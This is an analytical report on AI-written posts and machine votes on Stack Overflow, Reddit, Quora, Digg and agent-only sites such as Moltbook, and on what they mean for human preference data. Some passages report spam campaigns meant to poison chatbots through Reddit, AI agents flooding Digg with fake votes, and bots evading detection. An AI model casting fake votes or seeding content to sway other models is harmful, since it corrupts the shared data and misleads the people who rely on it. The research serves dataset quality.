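Stack Overflow made its own estimate of AI-written answers without using a detector. *GPT on the platform*, a June 2023 post by Philippe Beaudette on behalf of the company's community staff, describes the method. The site saves a draft a few seconds after a writer stops typing, so people who write their answers on the site usually leave several drafts, while people who paste in finished text leave few. Many users paste in answers they wrote themselves elsewhere, so a lack of drafts doesn't show that a particular answer came from AI. But a rise in the proportion of answers with few drafts across the whole site gives a rough estimate of how much AI text is being pasted in.

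By this method, Stack Overflow received about 700 ChatGPT answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of all answers. By June the number had fallen to between 70 and 100. The method misses answers that people retype, or paste and then edit for a while. Moderators were suspending users for posting ChatGPT answers, which gave people a reason to retype or edit them.

The suspensions suggested a much higher number. Before moderators could suspend people for using ChatGPT, about 0.4% of users who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within three weeks. Afterwards the figure was 6.6%. Staff calculated that if all these users had posted at least three machine-written answers each, the site would have received at least 330 a week. The company inferred this figure from the suspensions, as the moderators had not published a count.

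Stack Overflow concluded that moderators were probably suspending many people who had written their own answers. Staff had tested one popular detector on 500 answers from before ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged 1 in 5.5 at its normal threshold and 1 in 13 at a stricter one. If 2.5% of answers were machine-written, the detector at the stricter setting would wrongly flag about 75 of every 1,000 answers and correctly flag at most 25. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the company defended its new policy by citing an "alarmingly high rate of false positives" from such tools.

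But moderators and other users who looked for ChatGPT answers did not have to rely on detectors. In the comments listed in *Timeline for GPT on the platform*, one user described relying heavily on a person's posting history. An overnight change in a user's English or areas of expertise looks suspicious, but it can't be seen in a single answer. This could explain how people found machine-written answers that a detector would miss, and the draft count could also have been too low. The company admitted that it could not check individual cases, so the dispute remained unsettled.

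The gap also looks smaller as a share of weekly answers. If 700 answers were 2.5% of the weekly total, that total was about 28,000, and 330 would be a little over 1% of it. Because 330 was a minimum, the true number behind the suspensions could have been much higher, but the two sides may still have been arguing about a small share of the site's answers.

Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities and moderates r/AskHistorians, puts the machine-written share of Reddit at around 5% in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). That is close to the 4.4% from Pangram's detector, although Gilbert may have taken the figure from published estimates. The title of an interview study, *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), suggests that other moderators suspect they miss a lot.

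Moderators can have good reason to think the problem is larger than surveys find, because they remove some posts before most readers see them. They can also be too suspicious. Gilbert writes that r/AskHistorians has sometimes banned real people as bots, and that users there increasingly accuse each other of using AI. The accused are often real experts, in one case a famous historian.

People may grow more suspicious of AI over time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that on r/RealOrAI, where people guess whether pictures and videos are real, the odds of members mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. People may judge text differently, but a moderator who grew more suspicious in this way would report a rising share of AI posts even if the true share stayed the same.

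### Which parts of forums are most affected

On Reddit, opening posts are machine-written much more often than replies. Pangram classified 11.6% of opening posts as AI-written and 98.1% of replies as human-written. PPC Land reports that when Pangram compared posts and replies of similar length, opening posts were still 5.25 times as likely to be AI-written. This is good for preference data because datasets such as SHP use the opening post as the prompt and the replies as the answers that people voted on.

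Ibrahim and Zaki also found no sign that machine-written replies were building up faster in information-seeking communities than in hobby ones. They scored 223,775 comments with two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The difference was about −0.5 percentage points with Binoculars, with a margin of error of two to three points.

However, neither detector could reliably recognise replies from two of the four models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Fast-DetectGPT would score a GLM-5.2 reply higher than a person's only 55% of the time, and Binoculars 70%, where guessing would give 50%. So a smaller share of Reddit replies than posts may be machine-written, or people may be writing replies with models that these detectors can't recognise. Pangram's low figure for replies makes the first explanation more likely because it comes from a different detector, but Pangram's published false positive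 rate doesn't measure how many machine-written replies the detector misses.

The amount of machine-written text also varies with a community's subject. La Cava and colleagues found more machine-written comments in communities that answer factual questions, like r/askscience, and very few in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. Debate forums had the lowest levels overall, perhaps because people go there to express their own opinions. Ibrahim and Zaki's results are consistent with the finding on factual questions. In communities built around curiosity, including r/askscience and r/explainlikeimfive, the machine-written share of posts rose 5 to 8 percentage points more than in hobby communities. This estimate is rough because the curiosity group had only six communities.

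In the subreddits that La Cava and colleagues studied, about 2% of active users posted all the comments that the detector flagged as machine-written. These typically made up around a fifth of those users' comments. A few busy accounts could therefore heavily contaminate a small subreddit while barely affecting the average across Reddit.

Quora looks the worst of the three main forums, because the machine-written texts that Sun and colleagues found there were answers, which are what goes into preference pairs. The detector still flagged about one in five Quora answers in autumn 2024. Pangram's 2026 scan did not include Quora or Stack Exchange, so we can't use it to check whether Quora's share has kept falling or whether Stack Overflow's is still as low as Stack Overflow estimated in 2023.

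## How far have questions, answers and contributors fallen away?

Stack Overflow received about 207,000 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. Both counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database. PPC Land (2026) reported a query from early August 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, uses data up to 24 October.

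| Month | Questions, counted in August 2026 | Questions, counted in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | – | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | – | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |

Users had posted 808 questions in October by the 24th, a pace of about 1,040 for the full month. The monthly count barely changed between August and October, though three months is little evidence that the fall is over.

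### Why counts for the same month differ

The Data Explorer contains only questions that still exist, so deleted questions drop out of every later count. In mid-August a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Stack Overflow快死了！新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), put the July total at 1,304, between the two figures in the table. Almost a fifth of July's questions had gone by late October. Older months have had more time for deletions, so PPC Land argues that the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the counts show.

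Some counts rose between August and October, which deletions can't explain. The June 2026 figure went up by more than half and the December 2025 figure by a quarter. Moderators may have restored some questions, or the Data Explorer's copy of the database may have been incomplete in August, but these are guesses.

Other published figures differ more. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, from a list someone posted on GitHub. If that list was made soon after the month ended, about 30% of the month's questions have since disappeared. The later, lower counts are more useful for preference data because a new dataset normally can't include questions that no longer exist.

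### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The monthly count had already fallen by almost half when ChatGPT came out. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, when moderators began closing more questions and closing them faster. In PPC Land's yearly totals, the decline starts somewhat later. The totals stayed above 2 million from 2013 to 2017, fell to 1.76 million in 2019, recovered slightly in the first year of the pandemic, and reached 1.34 million in 2022.

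The yearly total then fell much faster, by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, when users posted only 108,981 questions.

AI is the obvious explanation for the change of pace, but Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the 2023 moderators' strike and Stack Overflow's changing rules on AI content also affected the numbers. New users had also long complained that the site was unwelcoming. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received unexplained negative scores.

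To separate AI's effect from that of these other causes, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that had less reason to lose users to ChatGPT. Two were Stack Exchange's mathematics sites, chosen because the first ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country. They measured how weekly posts on Stack Overflow changed relative to those on the other sites in the same weeks, so anything that affected all five sites equally, such as a holiday, cancels out.

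Questions and answers together fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites over the six months after ChatGPT's release. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, with a margin of error that just includes zero, so answers probably fell more than questions.

The moderators' strike can't explain this, because it began in June 2023, after the study's data end. But as Ibrahim and Zaki point out, comparing Stack Overflow with other websites does not rule out causes that affected only Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues partly address this by allowing each site its own long-term trend, and the result stayed much the same. They regard 25% as a minimum, since some people on the comparison sites must have switched to ChatGPT as well.

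The comparison with the four sites stops at mid-2023 because, by then, people in Russia and China had other capable models and models had become better at mathematics, so those sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. The 25% estimate therefore covers only the beginning of the fall. Stack Overflow's monthly questions have dropped by about 99% since November 2022, and there is no similar way to work out how much of that is due to AI.

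### Harder questions fell too

Familiar questions disappeared first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a working paper in which Neha Sharma and Simin Li analysed 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its tags, the labels users add such as "python" or "docker", had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total.

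A new combination of tags doesn't guarantee a new problem, but Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in the questions themselves. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, they used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly to see how questions about Python had changed. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in easier questions was concentrated in popular topics, where language models had the most text to learn from.

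Stack Overflow's management cited this shift in a reply to its critics on 29 October 2026, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. The company's senior vice-president of community wrote that 64% of respondents to its latest developer survey visit the site less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced ones and using the site to check AI-generated answers. The vice-president added that the public site is only one part of the company, and that the site's answers still reach people through the AI systems trained on them.

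The number of advanced questions has also fallen, although they make up a larger share of those that remain. If the Python percentages hold for the whole site, Stack Overflow received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025, a drop of 86%. Novel questions must have fallen too, because there were tens of thousands of them a month in mid-2023 and the site now gets about a thousand questions of all kinds. Sharma describes unsolved problems as the space that remains for people, but on Stack Overflow, at least, questions about such problems have declined nearly as much as the rest.

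The drop in survey responses is another sign of falling participation. The survey drew 89,184 responses in 2023, more than 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Stack Overflow recruits many respondents through its own site, so people who have stopped visiting are less likely to take part, and the 64% is probably too low for programmers in general.

### Who stopped contributing

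A preference pair needs at least two people to answer the same question and others to vote, so it matters which of them left. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that the average age of the accounts posting questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time posters fell by only 8%, while posts fell by about 22% among people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts and by about 15% among those with more than 100.

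The two studies define new users differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Someone who opens an account, reads for years and only then asks a first question counts as established in one study and new in the other.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted 926,739 users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT. Only 2.2%, about 20,000 people, were "producers", who posted at least ten times and mostly wrote answers. A smaller group of "consumers" posted as often but mostly asked questions.

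After ChatGPT's release, producers, who had written most of the answers, wrote fewer. Consumers, who had mostly asked questions, asked fewer and wrote more answers, and their answers became more similar in meaning to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions. The people who asked the questions accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers than before and a larger share of producers' answers. Kim and colleagues can't tell who used a chatbot, and they compare each group only with its own earlier trend. Still, some consumers had probably started posting answers with a chatbot's help.

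Experienced users also began to leave. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar*, less established users had always tended to leave first, but after 2022 high-reputation users began leaving faster and steadily closed the gap. Ching attributes this to experts getting less recognition for writing a real answer when anyone can produce one that looks expert. Departure rates alone can't confirm that explanation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest a simpler one, that an answer gets less attention when fewer people use the site.

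Newcomers who might have replaced these experts are less likely to stay. In an August 2026 preprint, described in SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University studied seven smaller Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. They grouped the sites by how easily a machine could produce the knowledge exchanged there, and measured the share of newcomers still active a year later.

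| Sites | Newcomers still active after a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Fall in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | about 80% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 30–50% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | about 40% |

The loss of newcomers was largest on the two sites with the most code, as one would expect if chatbots were the cause. But Cooking and Travel also kept about a quarter fewer of their newcomers, so either chatbots are drawing people away from those sites too or some of the loss has another cause.

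Very active users of the seven sites were about as likely to stay as before, which differs from Ching's result for Stack Overflow. But their numbers shrank on the two code-heavy sites because too few newcomers replaced those who left. On the Data Science site, the connected core of people who asked and answered each other's questions fell from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024. A group that small will rarely produce two competing answers, let alone enough votes to rank them.

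### Why Reddit fared differently

Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on Stack Overflow and on Reddit's developer communities, matching them by topic. By March 2023, questions on Stack Overflow had fallen markedly, and daily visits were about 12% lower than the researchers estimated they would have been without ChatGPT. They found no decline in posting on Reddit. They attribute the difference to "social fabric", meaning that people go to Reddit partly for each other's company, which a chatbot can't replace as easily as a piece of code.

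They did not measure social ties directly, and later evidence suggests that their explanation is incomplete. Ibrahim and Zaki counted monthly posts in 26 information-seeking Reddit communities and 90 hobby ones. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the information-seeking communities gained 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. If social ties were what protected Reddit, the information-seeking communities should have lost posts.

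Stack Overflow's strictness may be part of the explanation, since people have more reason to turn to a chatbot if a site might close their question than if somebody there will probably reply. None of these studies tests that idea.

Ibrahim and Zaki also show how easily an existing decline can look like an effect of AI. In communities built on idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, posts fell 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. But when the researchers repeated the calculation at 66 dates before the release, they found that these communities had already been losing about 18% a year. Studies that compare a site only with its own past, as Kim and colleagues do, are more exposed to this problem.

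In 2024 and 2025, the information-seeking communities had 24% more posts than in 2021 and 2022, again relative to the hobby communities, or about 13% more after correcting for earlier drift. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute this increase to ChatGPT. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and that May began showing AI summaries, which often draw on Reddit threads, above its search results. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate by Zhang, Cui and Zhang that the summaries raised the number of comments in affected communities by 12% without detectably changing the number of posts. The increase in comments matters for preference data because Reddit users post their answers as comments.

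The advantage of the information-seeking communities peaked in early 2024 and had mostly faded by the end of 2025, when the counts stop. The figures are also relative, so they would not show a rise or fall across all of Reddit. The only evidence for 2026 is indirect. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $549 million from advertising in one quarter, which would be hard without a large readership but is weak evidence of how many people post.

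### How many new pairs a month remain

Two answers to the same question form a preference pair only if their net votes differ. A question with *n* answers has at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs:

- one answer gives no pairs
- two answers give one pair
- three answers give three pairs
- four answers give six pairs

Most Stack Exchange questions have only one answer, so a minority of questions supplies all the pairs.

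Nobody publishes a monthly count of new preference pairs, but there are two rough ways to estimate one for Stack Overflow, both starting from 1,000 new questions a month. The first uses the *WorldPM* dataset, which contains about 15 million pairs from the whole Stack Exchange network. Stack Overflow alone holds about 24 million questions, so the network yielded at most about 0.6 pairs per question, which would give 600 pairs a month. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because it leaves out the questions on the other sites and old questions have had years to collect answers and votes.

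The second estimate takes at most one pair from each question, as Askell and colleagues did. The data that Kim and colleagues collected, from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after, averaged 1.37 answers per question. With that average, a third of questions could plausibly get two or more answers. If half of those have two answers with different net votes, one question in six yields a pair, or about 170 pairs a month. Both fractions are assumptions, and the second is less certain because two recent answers may well both have a score of zero.

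Stack Overflow therefore probably produces between 170 and 600 new pairs a month. The same two calculations give between 18,000 and 65,000 for November 2022.

The true number may well be below this range. If high-reputation users have kept leaving, there are probably now fewer than 1.37 answers per question, and the number of pairs falls faster than the number of answers because every pair needs a second answer. Deletions will also remove some questions later, as they did for July. Early evidence suggests that voting is less of a worry. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, five weeks after posting, the shares of answers with positive, zero and negative scores were the same after ChatGPT's release as before, but their data stop in 2023. The estimate also counts machine-written answers and machine votes as if they were human.

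Even at 600 pairs a month, Stack Overflow would yield about 7,200 a year, roughly as many as in the smaller purpose-made set that Wang and colleagues used to finish training their model. A developer could commission 600 pairs a month for about $780, at the $1.30 per human-labelled pair that Banerjee and colleagues assumed. Using new Stack Overflow votes therefore no longer saves much money, though paid workers may know less about an obscure programming problem than the people who run into it.

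Readers can also still vote on the archive. If developers come to Stack Overflow to check what a chatbot told them, as the company says, some may vote on old answers. Their votes would add information to existing pairs of answers, but would not supply answers about software released since those answers were written.

Other Stack Exchange sites may now matter more than Stack Overflow. The mathematics site is the most interesting because a reward model trained only on its votes was about as good as one trained on the whole network. It had 3.5 million posts by June 2023. If its activity has since fallen by about half, as activity on the physics and statistics sites has, it still receives more posts than Stack Overflow. But language models have become much better at mathematics, so its decline could be much steeper.

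Reddit is now the larger source of new preference pairs, because its advice communities kept up their posting and many of them gained comments. But its votes are less useful, since the reward model trained on them did worse than the one trained on Stack Exchange votes.

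## How many votes come from machines?

Reddit's votes work as preference data only if people cast them, and outsiders have no good way to check. Votes, unlike comments, contain no text for a detector to examine, and only the company that runs a site can see which accounts voted and when. Most of the evidence on machine votes therefore comes from companies describing their own sites.

Machine votes reach a forum in four ways. Vote sellers use simple bots to add votes to whatever a customer wants to promote. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and take actions, run accounts that post, comment and vote. Ordinary users ask an AI assistant which answer is better, or let it vote for them. A few new sites invite agents to vote openly. The evidence is best for these sites, but they matter least for existing datasets because nobody mistakes their votes for human ones.

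### Fake votes on Reddit

Reddit says it removes nearly 2 million "inauthentic" votes a day. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, first gave that number in June 2026, in a post about the site's 21st anniversary (PPC Land, 2026). The company repeated it in a July announcement covered by Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. PPC Land takes "inauthentic" to mean that a fake account cast the vote. That would include votes from simple bots and AI agents, but also from a person who runs several accounts by hand, so some of the removed votes may not come from machines.

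Fortune (2022) reported that Reddit's users gave 24 billion upvotes in 2022, or about 66 million a day. Two million a day is 3% of that. The percentage is probably lower now, because the 2022 figure leaves out downvotes and Reddit has grown since. It would be 1.5% if people now cast twice as many votes.

Reddit seems to remove a larger share of votes than of posts and comments. Users wrote about 8 million posts and comments a day in 2022, and the 25,000 or so that Reddit's systems now catch each day are 0.3% of that. Volunteer moderators remove many posts themselves, and the company probably doesn't count those removals, which explains part of the gap. A fake vote is also easier to produce than a fake comment, since it doesn't have to convince a reader.

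Votes that Reddit has already removed don't distort a dataset collected afterwards. What matters is how many fake votes it misses, which depends on its detection rate, here the share of fake votes that it catches:

$$\text{missed votes} = \text{removed votes} \times \frac{1 - \text{detection rate}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

This assumes that every removed vote really was fake. With 2 million removals a day and 66 million votes left standing, the results are:

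| Detection rate | Fake votes missed per day | Share of remaining votes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 105,000 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 500,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2 million | 3% |
| 20% | 8 million | 12% |

Huffman's post gave the number of removals but, as PPC Land notes, did not describe the detection systems in detail. Without a detection rate, the 2 million removals are consistent with a site almost free of fake votes and with one where fake votes make up an eighth of the total. It is also unclear how Reddit could measure that rate, because it would need a set of votes known to be fake. Researchers can test a text detector by generating machine-written posts in private, but to test vote detection the same way, they would have to manipulate a live site.

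Reddit also has commercial reasons to publicise the removals. PPC Land points out that the company sells advertising on the promise that its conversations reflect real opinion. Reddit supports that promise by reporting a large number of removals, but would undermine it by publishing an estimate of the votes it misses.

The count may not cover the votes that developers use. Social Media Today describes the removals as "inauthentic post votes", while Engadget and PPC Land write only "votes". Preference datasets such as SHP compare comments, so if Social Media Today's wording is exact, the count leaves out fake votes on those comments.

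Fake votes are unlikely to be spread evenly. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes companies and marketing agencies flooding Reddit with promotional posts, especially r/biohackers, a subreddit about improving one's own body and health. They hope that chatbots drawing on Reddit will repeat the promotion. The incident concerns posts, but the same companies would have an obvious reason to want votes on them. If 1% of votes across the site were fake, the share could therefore be much higher in subreddits about supplements or software, and almost zero in a subreddit about ancient history.

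### Accounts run by AI agents

Simple bots vote as their operator tells them to, and a group of them will often vote for the same things at about the same time, a pattern sites can look for. An AI agent can read a thread, write a plausible comment and vote on unrelated posts, so its account looks more like a person's. Reddit says it now uses language models to catch "highly subtle, coordinated patterns" that its older systems missed.

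Reddit's figures do not separate agents from simpler bots. In spring 2026, according to PPC Land, the company said that it removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. It also said that it would label permitted automated accounts and ask suspicious accounts to show that a person is behind them. Moderators lost one way of spotting bots in 2025, when Reddit let users hide their posting history, and they reported that bot farms were using the feature to avoid detection.

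Digg is the clearest example of a site that could not cope. It began in 2004 as a place where people voted on links. After fading, it reopened to the public in January 2026 under its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder, Alexis Ohanian. It closed again on 13 March, according to Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes the letter from Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explaining the decision.

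Digg had expected bots and planned to combine several signs of authentic participation to keep them out. Mezzell wrote that spammers noticed the site at once because Google still ranked its links highly, and that "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" arrived within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell concluded that nobody could trust the site's votes or comments.

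The letter doesn't give the number of fake votes or show how many of the accounts were agents rather than simple bots. Mezzell had a reason to emphasise bots, since they are a more sympathetic explanation for a failed launch than a lack of users. In the same letter, Mezzell concedes that offering an alternative to established sites "wasn't imaginative enough". Digg returned in May as an aggregator of AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

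Even so, Digg shows why fake votes do more damage on small sites. A new site has few real votes, so a number of fake votes that would barely affect Reddit can decide most of its rankings. The same should apply to small subreddits and to older forums where voting has dwindled.

### People who vote on an assistant's advice

A person casts a machine vote from a real account when they ask a chatbot which of two answers is right and then upvote its choice. Reddit's systems would be unlikely to detect this, because the account has a normal history, votes at a human pace and isn't coordinating with anyone.

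It is hard to say when a vote cast with a chatbot's help stops being human. A reader who has a chatbot explain some code and then decides which answer is better has made the choice, while one who only clicks on the chatbot's pick has not. Many cases will fall in between. For example, a developer who visits Stack Overflow to check a chatbot's solution may upvote the answer that matches it. That vote is as informative as any other if the developer ran the code first, but otherwise it mostly shows that the answer agreed with a chatbot.

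Machine voting is probably rarer than AI-assisted writing, because a vote takes one click and delegating it saves almost no effort. Estimates of how many posts are machine-written are therefore a poor guide to how many votes are. Assistants that can operate a web browser may make machine voting more common, since an assistant already reading a page for its user could also vote on it.

Paid annotators, the usual alternative to forum voters, have a stronger motive to let a language model choose for them. Workers paid per comparison earn more per hour if they do, while forum voters aren't paid at all. Developers who replace forum votes with paid comparisons may therefore still get machine judgements, although they can at least set rules for their workers and check the results.

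Researchers would probably have to ask people about AI-assisted voting on forums to measure it, because a site's logs would record it as an ordinary user's vote.

### How agents vote on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, copies Reddit's design but reserves posting and voting for AI agents. Because its votes are supposed to come from machines, researchers can study them without first identifying who cast them.

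Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected the site's posts and comments from its first 40 days:

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1,312,238 | 6,706,026 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Total upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Agents almost never downvoted. Downvotes on posts came to about 0.6% of upvotes, while on Reddit they typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes. Agents also rarely voted on comments, so Moltbook would supply few preference pairs. Since 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, two comments drawn at random from the whole site would both have none about 95% of the time.

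Downvotes remained rare after the launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until October and found that downvotes made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes on posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the shortage of votes to the agents' instructions. An agent that joins Moltbook downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. A separate reference file recommended upvoting good posts, but for the first month the checklist had no such step. Around 1 March, Moltbook added an instruction to upvote "every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

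Zerhoudi and colleagues take this as evidence that agents ignore general advice until it becomes an explicit step. But the rise is small, and the share of posts with an upvote fell over the same period, from 62.5% to 60.9%. They had only four days of data after the change, and the new checklist also told agents to post less, which nearly halved the number of posts. The site's other rule changes support their argument better. For example, when Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their first-day activity fell by 88%.

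### Do agents' votes track quality?

To test this, Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the correlation between a post's upvotes and its features. A correlation of 0 means two quantities have no linear relationship, and 1 means they rise together along a straight line. The correlation was 0.063 for the number of words and 0.018 for whether the post had a link. It was higher for the number of comments, at 0.317, which they attribute to visibility, since a post near the top of the feed attracts both comments and votes. They conclude that the votes "carry no signal".

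The test is too weak for that conclusion. Neither length nor a link makes a post good, and nobody judged whether the posts were accurate or useful. A few posts with thousands of upvotes can also distort this kind of correlation, and the median post had no upvotes. Length was, however, related to whether a post got any response. In the paper, posts that received any comments or upvotes averaged 147 words, compared with 34 for posts that received neither.

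De Marzo and colleagues used rank correlations, which compare how posts rank on each measure and so limit the effect of extreme values. Upvotes correlated at 0.48 with the author's karma (a score based on the votes an account has received), 0.46 with the author's follower count and 0.32 with the number of comments. In a statistical model of about 1.5 million posts, the number of comments explained 13.4% of the variation in upvotes. Adding six features of the comments' text, including how often they agreed, disagreed or asked questions, raised this only to 14.1%.

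This looks like voting by reputation, but there are other explanations. Karma comes from upvotes, so an author who consistently writes good posts will have plenty of both. Also, the six text features describe the replies, not the post that received the votes. Like Zerhoudi and colleagues, De Marzo and colleagues had no measure of whether a post deserved its score.

The subject of a post does seem to affect its upvotes. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that posts on philosophical questions received 1.58 times as many upvotes as others, after accounting for the number of comments. No other subject clearly added to a post's upvotes. Agents therefore respond to something in the content, but a preference for philosophy would not help much in ranking answers about a software error.

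De Marzo and colleagues also found that agents' upvotes grow more slowly than the number of comments. When comments double, upvotes rise by about 73%, whereas on Reddit they roughly double. The reason is unknown, but the researchers ruled out downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes and arguments in the comments as explanations.

Moltbook is also a less pure sample of machine votes than it appears. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Only about 12% of registered agents ever posted or commented. The site could not check whether an agent was acting on its own, so some votes may have come from people or simple scripts. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see the instructions owners give their agents, so even a vote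 that a language model chose may reflect what its owner told it to favour.

These results are therefore a poor guide to what agents do on human forums. Moltbook's agents mostly neglected voting because their checklist left it out, but someone who runs agents to promote a product will tell them what to upvote.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow launched a site in June 2026 for agents to share what they find. Many people now use agents to write software, and these agents often solve a problem that another agent has already solved, then lose the solution when the session ends. Mozilla has a similar open-source project called cq, according to InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own*.

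An agent with a problem first searches the site. If it finds nothing and later solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and asks its owner to approve it. Under Stack Overflow's instructions to agents, as copied in skills.sh's *sofa* (2026), other agents should vote on a post when they have judged it by reading it, and "verify" it only when they have tried the solution and can report whether it worked. The site combines the votes and reports into a trust score for each post, and counts a score of 60 or more as trusted.

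People have less control over the votes than over the posts. The company describes human approval as a step before a post is published, whereas agents vote through a programming interface. But each agent belongs to someone who logs in with a Stack Overflow account, and its record affects that person's standing. An earlier copy of the instructions, which pow-tac posted in *Stackoverflow for Agents Sofa*, also forbids voting solely to gain reputation and gives an agent no credit for activity on its own posts.

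The verification reports could be more useful than votes because they record what happened when an agent tried something, but they are still self-reports. In *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, goncalovelosa points out that an agent can wrongly believe a fix worked, whereas a company that runs its own coding agents can check the outcome with automated tests. The site gives verifications more weight than votes, according to goncalovelosa.

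Stack Overflow offers the results to AI companies as material for "fine-tuning, alignment, and evaluation". Since the votes are on a separate site, under accounts marked as agents, a developer can easily keep them apart from human votes. They would contaminate the human data only if someone merged them with the votes from the original site.

Stack Overflow's users disliked the idea. Goncalovelosa reports that the announcement on the company's discussion forum stood at minus 48 votes and all twelve replies were critical. In the most popular reply, a user asked how the company would make money from it. Another user pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms of service ban AI agents. Users also objected that posts on the new site do not carry the open licence that covers answers on the original.

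It is unclear how many agents use the site. The copy of its instructions on skills.sh, a directory of add-ons for agents, had 497 installations by November 2026. Agents can also get the instructions directly from Stack Overflow, so the true number is probably higher.

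## What do machine-written answers do to a preference dataset?

Suppose that people cast all the votes on a forum but software writes some of the answers. A preference pair contains two answers, so contamination reaches a larger share of pairs than of answers. If a share *c* of answers is machine-written, and a developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, then

$$\text{share of pairs with at least one machine-written answer} = 1 - (1 - c)^2$$

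The term $(1 - c)^2$ is the chance that people wrote both answers. Most of the contaminated pairs are mixed, with one human answer and one machine-written answer:

| Machine-written answers | Pairs with at least one | Mixed pairs | Pairs with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 13% | 24.3% | 22.6% | 1.7% |
| 39% | 62.8% | 47.6% | 15.2% |

The first two rows match Pangram's shares for short and long Reddit posts, and the last matches Quora's peak in 2023. A dataset that goes back to 2008 would have far fewer contaminated pairs.

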